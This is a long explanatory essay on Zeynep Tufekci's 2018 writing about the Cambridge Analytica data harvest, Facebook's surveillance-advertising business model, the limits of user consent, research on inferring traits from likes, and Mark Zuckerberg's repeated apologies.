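# Zeynep Tufekci on Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's surveillance business model

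## The Cambridge Analytica data harvest and how Facebook makes money

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy, part of the British SCL Group, that sold voter profiling and targeted advertising to American campaigns. In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer of London reported that it had obtained Facebook data on about 50 million people, almost none of whom had installed the app that collected it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, suspended the firm and blamed a researcher who had broken its rules. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci blamed Facebook's surveillance business model, in which the company records what people do, builds profiles from those records and sells advertisers access to those people.

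In 2018 Tufekci, a former programmer, was an associate professor at the University of North Carolina, a contributing opinion writer for The New York Times and the author of *Twitter and Tear Gas*, a book on networked protest. Her first response to the affair, *Facebook's Surveillance Machine* (2018), appeared in The New York Times on 19 March, two days after the newspapers' reports. Wired published *Why Zuckerberg's 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn't Fixed Facebook* (2018) on 6 April, and The New York Times published *We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook* on 9 April. She gave a long interview to the PBS documentary series Frontline on 22 May and wrote about the subject again in Wired in December.

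### The harvest, step by step

The scheme began with research by psychologists at the University of Cambridge, who had found that software could estimate someone's personality from the public Facebook pages that person had "liked". Using software to guess traits a person never disclosed from other data about them is called computational inference. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019, gives the example that liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality. It is the most detailed official account, but the Commission took the alleged facts as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by then and never answered the charges.

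In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher in the University of Cambridge's psychology department, had a Facebook app of a kind that Cambridge Analytica could not build for itself. Facebook's friends permission let an app collect data on the friends of whoever installed it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it was ending the permission, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app dated from November 2013, so he could go on collecting friends' data. He set up a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract in June 2014 with SCL Elections, a sister firm acting for Cambridge Analytica.

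That summer the survey platform Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves to answer a questionnaire and connect their Facebook accounts through Kogan's app, "thisisyourdigitallife", for a few dollars. At first, half of them refused to connect their accounts. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information. According to Phillips, the app still collected each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

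About 270,000 people installed the app. It collected the user ID, name, gender, birth date, current city and page likes of each of their friends it could reach. Friends could block this in their privacy settings if they knew the setting existed. Kogan had no questionnaire answers from the friends, so he trained his software on the people who had given both answers and likes, then ran it on the friends' likes. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.

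Kogan's company matched the scores to voter records in 11 states and sent the results to SCL Elections. In January 2015 the two sides signed a second agreement, which extended the work to the whole country and added names, birthdays, locations and selected likes. It was worth £200,000, according to a complaint against Facebook by the SEC (2019), the US securities regulator. Kogan had finished the transfers by the end of May 2015. Facebook's rules had allowed him to collect all of this data, but not to sell it or pass it on.

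On 11 December 2015 Harry Davies reported in The Guardian that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using a firm that had harvested Facebook data. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day, and Facebook told both to delete the data they held. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Grewal (2018), wrote in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that everyone involved had certified the deletion. According to the SEC, however, Kogan did not sign his certification until June 2016, and in it he admitted that he had handed over underlying Facebook data as well as personality scores. Cambridge Analytica signed a similar certification only in April 2017, after the presidential election. Facebook told none of the affected users. It was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's conditions, because the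 FTC had accused it of breaking its privacy promises.

On 16 March 2018, the day before the newspapers published, Facebook announced the suspensions and said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. Grewal added the next morning that the claim of a data breach was "completely false", because everyone involved had consented. Tufekci agreed that nobody had broken into anything but rejected the claim about consent.

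### How many people, and where

Through the friends permission, 270,000 installs reached fifty million people, or about 185 per install. Tufekci pointed out that Facebook users have a few hundred friends each on average. The lower figure of 185 is plausible because two installers often share friends and some people had turned the setting off.

On 4 April, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), raised the number to "up to 87 million", or about 322 per install, in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. The number rose because Facebook counted more cautiously, not because more data had been taken. Facebook (2018) told two German parliamentary committees that it had kept no record of when each person installed the app, so it counted everyone who had ever installed it, plus anyone who might have been their friend at any time between November 2013 and May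 2015. The number of installs is also uncertain. A senator quoted in iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg addresses Cambridge Analytica scandal* put the app's users at approximately 300,000, which would lower the ratio to 290.

Only 65 people in Germany installed the app, but Facebook counted another 309,815 people there as potentially affected because they may have been friends with someone who installed it, in Germany or elsewhere.

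Only part of this data reached Cambridge Analytica. Phillips estimated that Kogan and the firm harvested data on 50 to 65 million friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. The SEC alleged that Kogan transferred data on about 30 million Americans, or roughly 111 per install. Fifty million or more is a fair figure for the people whose data left Facebook without their knowledge, but 30 million is a better figure for those whose data Cambridge Analytica could have used to profile voters.

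Two details in Tufekci's March column need correcting. She wrote that Cambridge Analytica itself recruited the quiz takers, and that it did so through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The SEC alleged that Kogan's company hired a survey firm to recruit them, and according to Phillips the large-scale recruitment took place on Qualtrics. These errors do little to weaken her argument, because Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections paid the costs, inserted some of the questions and dealt directly with the panel provider about timing. They paid just over $500,000, or about two dollars per install and one cent for each of the 50 million people. Who recruited the quiz takers matters more to Facebook's defence, which is that Kogan, as the developer, accepted its rules and then broke them.

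In her Wired essay, Tufekci names Kogan but places all 87 million people in the United States. According to Facebook's country figures, reproduced in Neowin's *Over 87 million people may be affected by Facebook data breach*, 70.6 million of them, or 81.6 per cent, were there, and the Philippines, Indonesia and the United Kingdom had more than a million each. Two days before the essay appeared, Schroepfer had written that the people were "mostly in the US".

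### What Facebook sells

Facebook makes almost all its money from advertisers, not app developers. According to the company's accounts, advertising brought in $55.0 billion of its $55.8 billion revenue in 2018, or 98.5 per cent. In its latest annual report, Meta (2026) put advertising at $196.2 billion of $201.0 billion for 2025, or 97.6 per cent. Apps such as Kogan's served this business indirectly. The SEC described them as one of the ways Facebook kept users engaged, and Facebook told investors that its finances depended on engagement.

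Facebook's business relies on records of people's behaviour, many of which come from outside Facebook. On its own site, the company records what people enter about themselves and what they like, and uses this to assign them "interests". Elsewhere, it relies on code that other companies put on their pages, such as tracking pixels, which report visits to Facebook, and the Like button, which sends information when a page loads. Facebook told the German committees that it receives the visitor's IP address, device identifiers, cookies and the name of the site or app, even if the visitor has logged out or has no account. According to the news report *Facebook responds in writing to Congress' questions from Zuckerberg's testimony* (2018), 8.4 million websites carried the Like button during one week that April, and website owners had installed 2.2 million pixels.

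Tufekci added data bought from brokers, such as financial information, to this list. Facebook was already cutting back on broker data in the spring of 2018, when it announced the end of a product that let outside data companies offer their own targeting categories on the site. Tufekci also wrote in Wired that Facebook had kept the content of Android users' text messages. Schroepfer said the company had reviewed the feature and collected only a history of calls and texts, not their content, from people who had switched it on. The only support for this denial is the company's own word.

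Tufekci also accused Facebook of keeping shadow profiles of people without accounts, drawn from other people's data. Facebook denied creating any but confirmed that it receives information about nonusers from websites and apps. That confirmation leaves open whether Facebook compiled a dossier on each nonuser and whether it used data their friends had uploaded, as Tufekci maintained.

With the profiles in place, an advertiser can reach people in three main ways, which Facebook illustrated for the German committees:

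- The advertiser describes an audience. A bike shop in Berlin asks for women in the city who have liked a page about bikes.
- The advertiser uploads its own customer list, for example of email addresses. Facebook finds the matching accounts and does not reveal which ones matched.
- The advertiser has a pixel on its site. A retailer asks Facebook to show an advertisement to people who put a certain pair of shoes in their basket and left.

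In each case the advertiser receives a report on what kinds of people saw its message, but not their names. This is why Facebook could truthfully say that it does not sell data, and Tufekci did not dispute it. "Facebook doesn't sell your data. Facebook sells you," she said in an April interview with Democracy Now!, *Facebook Doesn't Sell Your Data. It Sells You*. Facebook has a commercial reason to work this way, because an advertiser that owned the profiles could do its own targeting, while one that only rents access has to keep paying. Tufekci wrote in Wired that Facebook gave up nothing when it promised after the scandal to keep data inside the company, since that was how it already made its money.

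Users could switch off some uses of their data in Facebook's settings. Under an opt-in rule, a company may instead collect data only after the person has actively agreed. In Europe, Meta has since tried an arrangement that regulators call "pay or consent", in which users choose between paying a fee and accepting tracking for advertisements.

Tufekci's clearest example of what the system can do is the lookalike audience, a group that Facebook's software selects because its members resemble people on a list the advertiser has uploaded. In Frontline's *Zeynep Tufekci* (2018), she described a campaign that uploads the details of 1,000 supporters and asks for more people like them in Michigan. Facebook matches the list to accounts and looks for others in the state with similar profiles, and the campaign pays a few pennies to advertise to each of them. The campaign doesn't need a psychologist or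 a questionnaire, and it never learns who these people are or what they have in common with its supporters. Tufekci doubted Cambridge Analytica's boasts and called its people "hucksters". In her view, anyone could buy directly from Facebook the kind of targeting that the public feared the consultancy had built.

This is a form of microtargeting, which means showing a message only to people selected by their individual profiles. She contrasted it with an advertisement in a travel magazine, where the link between reader and product is obvious and every subscriber sees the same page. She also gave a darker example, a casino whose advertising software learns to find people on the edge of a manic episode without anyone at the casino intending it. She based this on research showing that such episodes can be predicted from signals that include the tone of people's posts. The research does not establish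 that Facebook made such predictions. Zuckerberg stated in *Zuckerberg Responses to Hassan QFRs*, his written answers to a US senator, that Facebook does not analyse the text of posts or messages to target advertisements.

People who dislike these practices still tend to stay on Facebook. Tufekci attributed this to network effects, in which a service becomes more useful, and harder to leave, as more people join. She told Frontline that Orkut was popular in Brazil, but that Brazilians with friends or relatives abroad also needed Facebook, and few people wanted to keep up two accounts.

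### The warning of 2012

Tufekci had objected to this kind of targeting long before the scandal, when Barack Obama's campaign used it. She published *Beware the Big Data Campaign* (2012) in The New York Times that November, and announced it on a Princeton research centre's blog as *Beware the Smart Campaign*. She reported that the campaign had given every potential swing-state voter four scores. These estimated how likely the person was to support Obama, how likely they were to vote, how easily a nudge would get an irregular voter to the polls, and how open the person was to persuasion on a particular issue.

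She worried that persuasion was moving out of public view, though she did not accuse the campaign of misleading anyone. Opponents and journalists can challenge a false television advertisement, but not a message that only its chosen recipients see. She also expected the methods to favour the side with more money, and she asked that campaigns put every message they send in a public database. In the comments under CITP's *My NYT Op-Ed*, Benjamin Mako Hill replied that the older techniques of mass persuasion frightened him just as much, and that he was not convinced the new ones worked much better. The column offered little evidence that they did, beyond the campaign's own field tests and the close results in four states.

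The column helped make Tufekci one of the most prominent academic critics of data collection by Facebook and other companies, according to Brown (2018), in *Meet the Professor Who's Warning the World About Facebook and Google*. It is broader than the warning about advertising on Facebook that she later described to Frontline. It mentions browsing habits, purchases and "social media footprints", and never names Facebook.

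She also told Frontline that senior people from Obama's data and social media teams had given her three replies. Some told her she was out of her mind. Others conceded that the tools were horrible but said it was a race, and the other side would use them too. The third group believed the tools would always belong to Democrats, because they required science, and a party that rejected climate science would never be able to hire data scientists. She was recalling these replies nearly six years later and named nobody. She recalled telling the third group that they were the ones out of their minds. She also thought Republicans would not need to hire data scientists, because Facebook would do the work for them, though she did not say she had told the group this. By her account, this happened in 2016, when Facebook staff showed Donald Trump's campaign how to find and target its voters.

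## The March 2018 column, which blames the business model

In her column of 19 March 2018, Tufekci agreed with Grewal, Facebook's lawyer, that the Cambridge Analytica case was not technically a breach. She found it more troubling than that, calling it "an all-too-natural consequence of Facebook's business model". Kogan had used a feature that Facebook itself offered to developers.

Tufekci's argument starts with Facebook's customers, the advertisers and political campaigns that pay to target people precisely. This gives Facebook a reason to learn all it can about people, including what they buy in shops, and to compile profiles of people who never joined. The column leaves this link between profit and data collection mostly implicit, but Tufekci spelled it out for Frontline two months later: "the more data they have, the more they can target." Outsiders can't see what clients do with the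 system, and nobody can overrule the company's decisions. She concluded that a business built this way "will inevitably be misused".

Some of the misuse she imagined was by Facebook itself, which might suspend a candidate who campaigned for privacy laws, share data with only one side, or charge favoured candidates less for advertising. She offered no evidence that it had done any of this, but complained that nothing prevented it. She was harsher about Facebook's decision in 2015 to take Cambridge Analytica's word that the data was gone. If the company did not understand how dangerous the data was, she wrote, it "had no business collecting anyone's data in the first place". She suspected that it understood very well, because its stock market value of half a trillion dollars depended on collecting such data.

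She also rejected the obvious advice to leave Facebook. In many countries Facebook and its other products are effectively the whole internet, some employers and landlords demand to see a profile, and many volunteer groups, campaigns and protests organise nowhere else. In the comments on the security writer Schneier's (2018) post about the column, a reader signing as Fredric objected that she had asked whether everyone should leave and then answered whether a few people should. Fredric argued that if enough people left, network effects would work against Facebook. Organisers would have to advertise their events elsewhere, and landlords who insisted on a profile would lose good tenants. The logic is sound, but the first people to leave lose the most. Another commenter said their mother, who refused to join, could no longer find out about local events. Leaving would also do little about the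 data Facebook receives on people without accounts.

### Consent

Grewal's defence was that users had consented. The simplest objection is that more than 99 per cent of the people affected had never installed the app. They were friends of people who had, and they had "consented" only by leaving a privacy setting unchanged. Tufekci thought that most of them had no idea anyone was taking their data.

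The settings were also hard to find and use. Tufekci told Democracy Now! that even she sometimes got lost in Facebook's menus, and that there was no single button to stop the company from collecting data. Even the people who installed the app consented on the basis of its false promise about identifying information. The FTC published that detail only in 2019, and it strengthens her 2018 argument.

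She then argued that even someone who had explicitly agreed to hand over their data could not know what they were giving away, because software can infer traits that nobody typed in, and researchers keep finding more traits it can infer. She wrote that consent to such open-ended collection "can be neither fully informed nor truly consensual".

Her last point was that nobody can take the data back. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), later found good evidence for this on Cambridge Analytica's computers. The company's staff had searched its servers for Kogan's data in early 2016 to delete it. In April 2017, around the time a director certified to Facebook that everything was gone, they were still running scripts to remove more of it from linked databases and backups. Investigators also found data in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that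 copies had gone to the University of Toronto and to another company, Eunoia Technologies.

The argument from inference may invalidate too many kinds of consent. If unforeseeable uses cancel consent, nobody can validly agree to publish a diary or give blood to a research archive, because later methods may extract new facts from those too. Tufekci partly avoids this problem because she was writing about data collection that is continuous, extensive and practically irrevocable. How much the argument matters in practice depends on what software can infer.

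### What likes give away

Tufekci wrote that algorithms did "a pretty good job" of inferring personality, sexual orientation, political views, mental health and history of substance abuse from likes alone. The leading study at the time was *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used data from 58,466 American users of the Facebook app myPersonality, who volunteered their likes (170 each on average), profile details and, in many cases, test results.

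The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things a person could like. They compressed each row, usually to 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to occur together. Then they fitted ordinary regressions to predict each trait from those numbers, and tested the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting.

The model correctly distinguished a randomly picked Democrat from a randomly picked Republican 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The figure was 95 per cent for black and white Americans, 88 for gay and straight men and 75 for gay and straight women. It was between 65 and 73 per cent for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes.

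These scores make the software sound more powerful than it is, because real populations do not come in matched pairs. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample counted as gay. Suppose the software correctly flagged 80 per cent of gay men and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of straight men, which is roughly consistent with a pairwise score of 88. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 gay men and 191 straight ones. An advertiser might be very pleased with that list, because it raises the share of gay men in the audience from 4 per cent to 15. But being on it could be disastrous for the 191 straight men in a country that persecutes gay people, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life.

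Predictions of personality were much less accurate. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains, a correlation of 0.40 means that two measures share only 16 per cent of their variance. Tufekci's sentence is therefore well supported for sexual orientation and party but overstates the case for personality. The study recorded whether people drank, smoked or took drugs, which is not the same as a history of abuse, and it did not include predictions of mental illness.

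The best support for her consent argument comes from the particular likes that revealed people's traits. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, which nobody could have guessed when deciding whether to click. A year after the column, *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported that likes and status updates also predicted income, with a correlation of up to 0.43 in a sample of 2,623 Americans. Someone who installed Kogan's app in 2014 could not have taken that into account.

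Language models have since made this kind of inference possible for people with no training data and little skill. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only the advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook, about 435,000 impressions. With some added context about Australia, the model identified gender correctly 76 per cent of the time and party preference 42 per cent of the time. Guesses based on national figures would be right about party 20 per cent of the time, and the model did no better than such guesses on income. Chen and colleagues call the results accurate, which overstates the party result, since the model was wrong more often than right. In a smaller test, stronger models did better on gender but not on party, so the advertisements may contain only limited political information.

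Models with web access need even less information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports moderate to high accuracy in inferring demographics from a username alone. Personality remains harder to infer, at least for small models. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found age and gender easier to predict than personality from online comments, much as Kosinski and colleagues had with likes.

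Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, came closest to testing whether people can foresee what can be inferred from their data. They showed 240 Americans four short texts each and asked which of eight personal attributes a language model could infer from them. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers revealed the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, participants succeeded 28 per cent of the time. The study used synthetic texts rather than Facebook likes, but people who struggle to judge what can be inferred from a short text are unlikely to do better with years of clicks.

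### Whether advertising caused the leak

The column's main claim, unlike these points, depends on why the data got out. The friends permission attracted developers, not advertisers, and helped the advertising business only indirectly. That business kept growing after Facebook closed the permission, and its revenue more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, so Facebook evidently did not need the permission to make money from surveillance.

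Tufekci herself strengthened this objection when she wrote in Wired that Facebook sacrificed nothing by keeping data inside the company. If she was right, Facebook had a commercial interest in guarding its profiles from people like Kogan. A social network funded by subscriptions could have made the same mistake if it wanted developers badly enough.

A weaker causal claim is easier to support. The business model explains why Facebook held so much data, and it may explain why the company policed developers so loosely. According to the ICO, Kogan asked Facebook on 6 May 2014 to extend his access to user data beyond May 2015, for research. Facebook refused because the request broke its rules, yet it left his app running for the whole grace period. Kogan signed the contract with SCL Elections in June 2014. Facebook had therefore examined the app and found a problem with the request, but still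 let the harvest go ahead. A company might behave this way because losing other people's data does it little harm, or because it is overstretched. Tufekci told Frontline that Facebook was badly understaffed, though she thought profit partly explained that too.

Her claim is strongest without Cambridge Analytica. When Facebook's system works as intended, paying clients can act on profiles of people who do not know what those profiles contain. She told Democracy Now! that even if Facebook stopped every leak, the scale of its collection and the sale of people's attention would remain "a huge problem". There is some evidence of this kind of harm. In their Australian data, Chen and colleagues noticed that socioeconomically vulnerable people saw more gambling advertisements, which is close to Tufekci's example of the casino. Their check was preliminary and does not show whether the advertisers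 asked for those people or Facebook's software found them.

"Inevitably" is still too strong. In a Frontline interview, Tufekci called the business model "prone to corruption", which is easier to defend. She also said it "almost doesn't matter who runs the company" while its incentives stay the same. Yet she credited Facebook with holding back from some surveillance and targeting it could have done, and thought a company run entirely by Wall Street might do worse. If she is right about that, the people in charge have some room to resist the incentives.

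### Whether the targeting worked

Another objection is that Cambridge Analytica's profiling barely worked, so the public had little reason for alarm. The column is vulnerable to this because in it Tufekci repeated employees' claims that the data had been the backbone of the firm's work in the 2016 election. By May, she was dismissing the firm's people as hucksters and arguing instead that "Facebook itself is exactly what people fear Cambridge Analytica was."

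The ICO largely confirmed her low opinion of the firm. Its investigators went through 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found mostly standard methods from freely available software libraries. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Some staff also doubted the models and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

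This fits the research on likes, in which personality was one of the weaker predictions. Facebook still has a consent problem, because the same likes predict party and sexual orientation much better.

The regulator, the ICO, wrote in its letter that Cambridge Analytica's poor data practices would probably have brought further action had the firm stayed in business. Some coverage still treated the letter as an acquittal, such as the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had played a part in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine whether any specific piece of campaigning used it. Some equipment was damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that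 had followed the case complained that the letter was too narrow. It did not address a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting.

The letter also supports the part of Tufekci's answer about Facebook itself. The ICO concluded that nobody could have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data he shared with the firm was about American voters. Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, gave personal data to a contractor called AggregateIQ, which used Facebook's standard tools to build lookalike audiences from it.

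The best evidence on whether such tools change votes comes from an experiment that academics ran with Meta, which had no power to block publication. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe it in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a 2025 working paper that appeared in a journal in March 2026. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, they removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a random group and replaced them with non-political ones. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the political advertisements targeted with data from the advertiser (customer lists, records of website visitors and lookalike audiences). Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

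Removing the advertisements made no detectable difference to people's political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinion of Trump. The researchers could rule out any effect on his favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations. Trump did slightly better in the group that lost only the list-targeted advertisements, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. It also did not appear when the researchers removed all political advertisements.

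The study does not rule out a meaningful effect on votes. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for a party's candidate as plus one, a vote for the opponent as minus one and anything else as zero. On that scale, seeing all the advertisements instead of none gained a party an estimated 2 votes per 100 of its own supporters, with a confidence interval from just below zero to just above 4. They could not exclude a return of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with an earlier estimate of about 6 for television. Gains of that size would be well worth a campaign's money, though they would partly cancel out when both parties advertise.

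The advertisements also looked little like the hidden persuasion Tufekci had feared in 2012. Advertisers used their own data to target 62 per cent of the political impressions, but the presidential campaigns mostly reached their own supporters. Fundraising accounted for 46 per cent of the presidential impressions and persuasion for 26 per cent. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

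The experiment covers only the last weeks of a race in which few people were still open to persuasion, so it is much weaker evidence about a primary, a local election or 2016. It also compared seeing the advertisements with not seeing them, so it cannot show whether a personalised message works better than a general one. In a companion study, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found that staying off either site before the same vote had little or no effect on people's political views. That counts against the column's broader charge that Facebook makes its money at the expense of public life, but a test this short would not detect damage that builds up over years.

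If targeting barely persuades, Tufekci's fear of a public "nudged and manipulated according to our individual vulnerabilities", as she put it on Democracy Now!, is much less warranted, at least for presidential elections. Any claim that Kogan's data put Trump in office, which Tufekci did not make, would also be much weaker.

Her argument about consent does not depend on any effect on voters. A man loses some privacy when software guesses his sexuality, whether or not he clicks on the advertisement that follows. Her 2012 objection to hidden messages also stands, though it matters less if they change few minds. Her worry that Facebook might charge a favoured candidate less depends partly on how well the advertising works, since a discount is worth only as much as the advertising it buys. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that the advertising paid for itself through donations alone.

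## The Wired essay on Zuckerberg's apologies

On 6 April 2018, eighteen days after her column on Facebook's business model, Tufekci published an essay in Wired about Mark Zuckerberg's apologies. Zuckerberg, who ran the company, had just spent two weeks apologising for Cambridge Analytica in interviews and was due to testify in Congress the following week. The essay compares those apologies with his earlier ones, the first of which he made before Facebook existed.

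### The apologies from 2003 to 2018

In 2003, while a student at Harvard, Zuckerberg built Facemash, a website that took students' photographs from the university's internal network without their consent and asked visitors to rate how attractive they were. After an outcry he apologised for his "neglect to consider how quickly the site would spread". The apology, as Tufekci quotes it, included no promise.

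Facebook launched in 2004 and introduced News Feed in 2006. The feature gathered on one page the information about friends that users previously had to look up piece by piece. Users got no warning and no privacy controls. Zuckerberg called this "a big mistake on our part" and admitted that the company had explained the feature badly and done even worse at giving people control over it. Facebook added controls within days and kept the feature.

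In 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, an advertising system that made people's purchases public without proper consent. Fifty thousand users signed a petition titled "Stop invading my privacy". Zuckerberg apologised, wrote that he was not proud of how the company had handled it and promised to do better. Facebook closed Beacon two years later as part of a lawsuit settlement. According to Tufekci, Zuckerberg had written four posts on the company's blog by 2008, all apologies or attempts to explain decisions that had upset users.

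The 2010 apology is the most important on her list. Facebook had made key types of information public without proper warning. Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that "We just missed the mark" and promised privacy controls "much simpler to use" in the coming weeks. In March 2018 the company published an announcement titled "It's Time to Make Our Privacy Tools Easier to Find", which said it would put controls that were spread over nearly 20 screens in one place. Tufekci presents this as the same promise made twice, eight years apart. That is slightly unfair, because Facebook did release simpler controls in the week of the 2010 article. But the controls evidently did not stay simple, and nobody outside the company could force Facebook to keep them simple.

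She mentions the 2011 consent decree only in passing. She leaves out Zuckerberg's response, a blog post that conceded a number of mistakes, including Beacon, and announced two new privacy officers. She also leaves out an FTC charge that would have helped her argument, that users who restricted their information to "Friends Only" were still exposing it to the apps their friends used. The FTC had therefore described the friends permission in a public complaint more than two years before Kogan used it, and Facebook kept the permission after it settled.

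In 2018 Facebook first defended itself by saying users had consented. When that failed, Zuckerberg gave interviews to The New York Times, CNN, Recode, Wired and Vox but not, Tufekci points out, to the Guardian and Observer reporters who had broken the story. He told CNN he was "really sorry that this happened".

### What the repetition is evidence of

Tufekci concludes that readers should see these apologies as a symptom of "a profound crisis of accountability" rather than as promises to improve. She reasons that very few people get to enrich themselves through decisions that erode other people's privacy, apologise in much the same words for 14 years, and keep making those decisions. Usually a board or regulator would step in, or customers would leave. Facebook's users could do little except complain at each scandal, so they never got more than an apology.

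She calls the whole series "basically the same betrayal", which oversimplifies it. News Feed showed people updates about their friends that they could already have looked up, while Beacon published purchases that users hadn't chosen to post, and Kogan's app took data out of Facebook. The episodes are more alike in how the company behaved. It made a change, waited for the reaction, and then kept as much of the change as it could.

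A list of apologies also has no baseline, because it leaves out the decisions that upset nobody. Nor would a company be more accountable if it never apologised. The New York Review of Books added an apology from July 2018, after Zuckerberg suggested in an interview that Holocaust deniers might be making an honest mistake. By 2021, according to the New Yorker article *The Moral Bankruptcy of Facebook*, reporters at The New York Times had learned that Facebook's communications staff were discussing how executives could be "less conciliatory" and how to keep Zuckerberg away from scandals. A spokesperson denied any change of approach. If the report was right, Facebook had found a way to apologise less without giving anyone more power over it.

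### Community, Apple and the votes

Zuckerberg often called Facebook's two billion users a "community", and Tufekci complained that no interviewer had asked him what he meant. She defines a community as people with "reciprocal rights, powers, and responsibilities". Facebook's users had no such powers. They could not take their network of contacts to another service, and Facebook copied serious rivals, such as Snapchat, or bought them, as it did Instagram and WhatsApp. She told Frontline that Facebook alone decided what data to collect and what people saw first, and that two billion people belong to many communities. Zuckerberg could reply that people often use the word loosely, but her objection has more force where he used it to justify a decision, as when he told Vox that he decided everything by what mattered "to our community" and paid much less attention to advertising.

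In the same interview Zuckerberg defended Facebook against criticism from Apple's chief executive. Tufekci reports that he said anyone who thought Apple cared more about its users had "Stockholm syndrome", in which hostages come to sympathise with their captors. She replied that Apple charged a lot for its phones but put encryption hardware in all of them, delivered security updates on time and had largely locked itself out of its customers' data. Apple's permissions also stopped Facebook from accessing iPhone users' text messages. She suggested that the people with Stockholm syndrome were Facebook's own staff, who were well educated and free to disagree but had apparently never persuaded Zuckerberg that the company depended on surveillance.

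Tufekci also thought Facebook's philosophy of openness was one-sided. Zuckerberg had bought the houses around his own and put tape over his computer's camera. His employees were furious when someone leaked an internal memo in favour of growth at all costs, although Facebook had routinely imposed that kind of exposure on its users.

Tufekci's claim that Zuckerberg "controls all the voting stock" is wrong. According to Facebook's filings, he had about 60 per cent of the votes in 2018, mostly through a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders could and did vote against him, but they could not win. Her argument depends only on his having a majority, and she was more accurate a few weeks later when she told Frontline that he had "the controlling stock".

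The essay is less hostile than its title suggests. Tufekci grants that Facebook is valuable to its users and notes that her own book documented its usefulness to campaigns against censorship. She also accepts that executives care about users and do not make every decision for profit. She attributes Facebook's intrusions to a mixture of the profit motive, the incentives of the business model and the founders' ideology.

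### One ruler or one set of incentives

Tufekci ends the essay by calling Zuckerberg Facebook's "sole sovereign" and saying that he should not be making all these decisions alone. That is in tension with her remark in a Frontline interview a few weeks later that it "almost doesn't matter who runs the company". In the interview, she also called the intense interest in his character "almost misguided" and wished the problem were only Zuckerberg, because then people could replace him with a "good king". She described him as a young man in over his head, surrounded by flatterers since his early twenties, and thought the film *The Social Network* had misled the public by portraying him as a status-seeker.

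Most of this is consistent if Tufekci objects to the position Zuckerberg holds rather than to him personally. She asked Frontline "who died and made him the king of the public sphere", and that question would apply equally to a wiser successor.

The two texts do differ on what would happen if Zuckerberg lost some of his power. If incentives alone determine what Facebook does, sharing his votes among other investors would change little. But his majority lets him defy them. An ordinary chief executive who gave up a profitable form of tracking might lose the job, whereas Zuckerberg, as Tufekci notes in the essay, liked to boast of overruling his shareholders. So who runs Facebook probably matters more than who runs most companies of its size, and Zuckerberg has less excuse than most chief executives for blaming the market.

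### Zuckerberg's replies

Zuckerberg's best argument, which he made to Vox, is that a service meant to connect everyone has to be free for people with little money, and that advertising is the only sensible way to fund it. Tufekci quotes his previous sentence, in which he calls it "extremely glib" to say that a company cannot care about users who do not pay, but she leaves out this reason. Her comparison with Apple does not rebut it, since many of Facebook's users could never afford an iPhone. But his argument supports only advertising in general. Advertising also let television and newspapers reach poor people without keeping a profile of each one.

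On 10 April, four days after the essay appeared, Zuckerberg told two Senate committees that Facebook had taken too narrow a view of its responsibility, that this was his mistake and that he was sorry. Senator John Thune then raised Tufekci's point in words close to her headline, asking how this apology differed from those of the previous 14 years. Zuckerberg answered that nobody could build a company of that size from a dorm room without making mistakes, and that Facebook tried not to repeat the same ones. He said the company's philosophy was changing: it had once thought that giving people tools was enough, but now accepted that it had to make sure people used them well. His answer reasonably explained why the errors had happened, but he offered no outside check to catch future errors.

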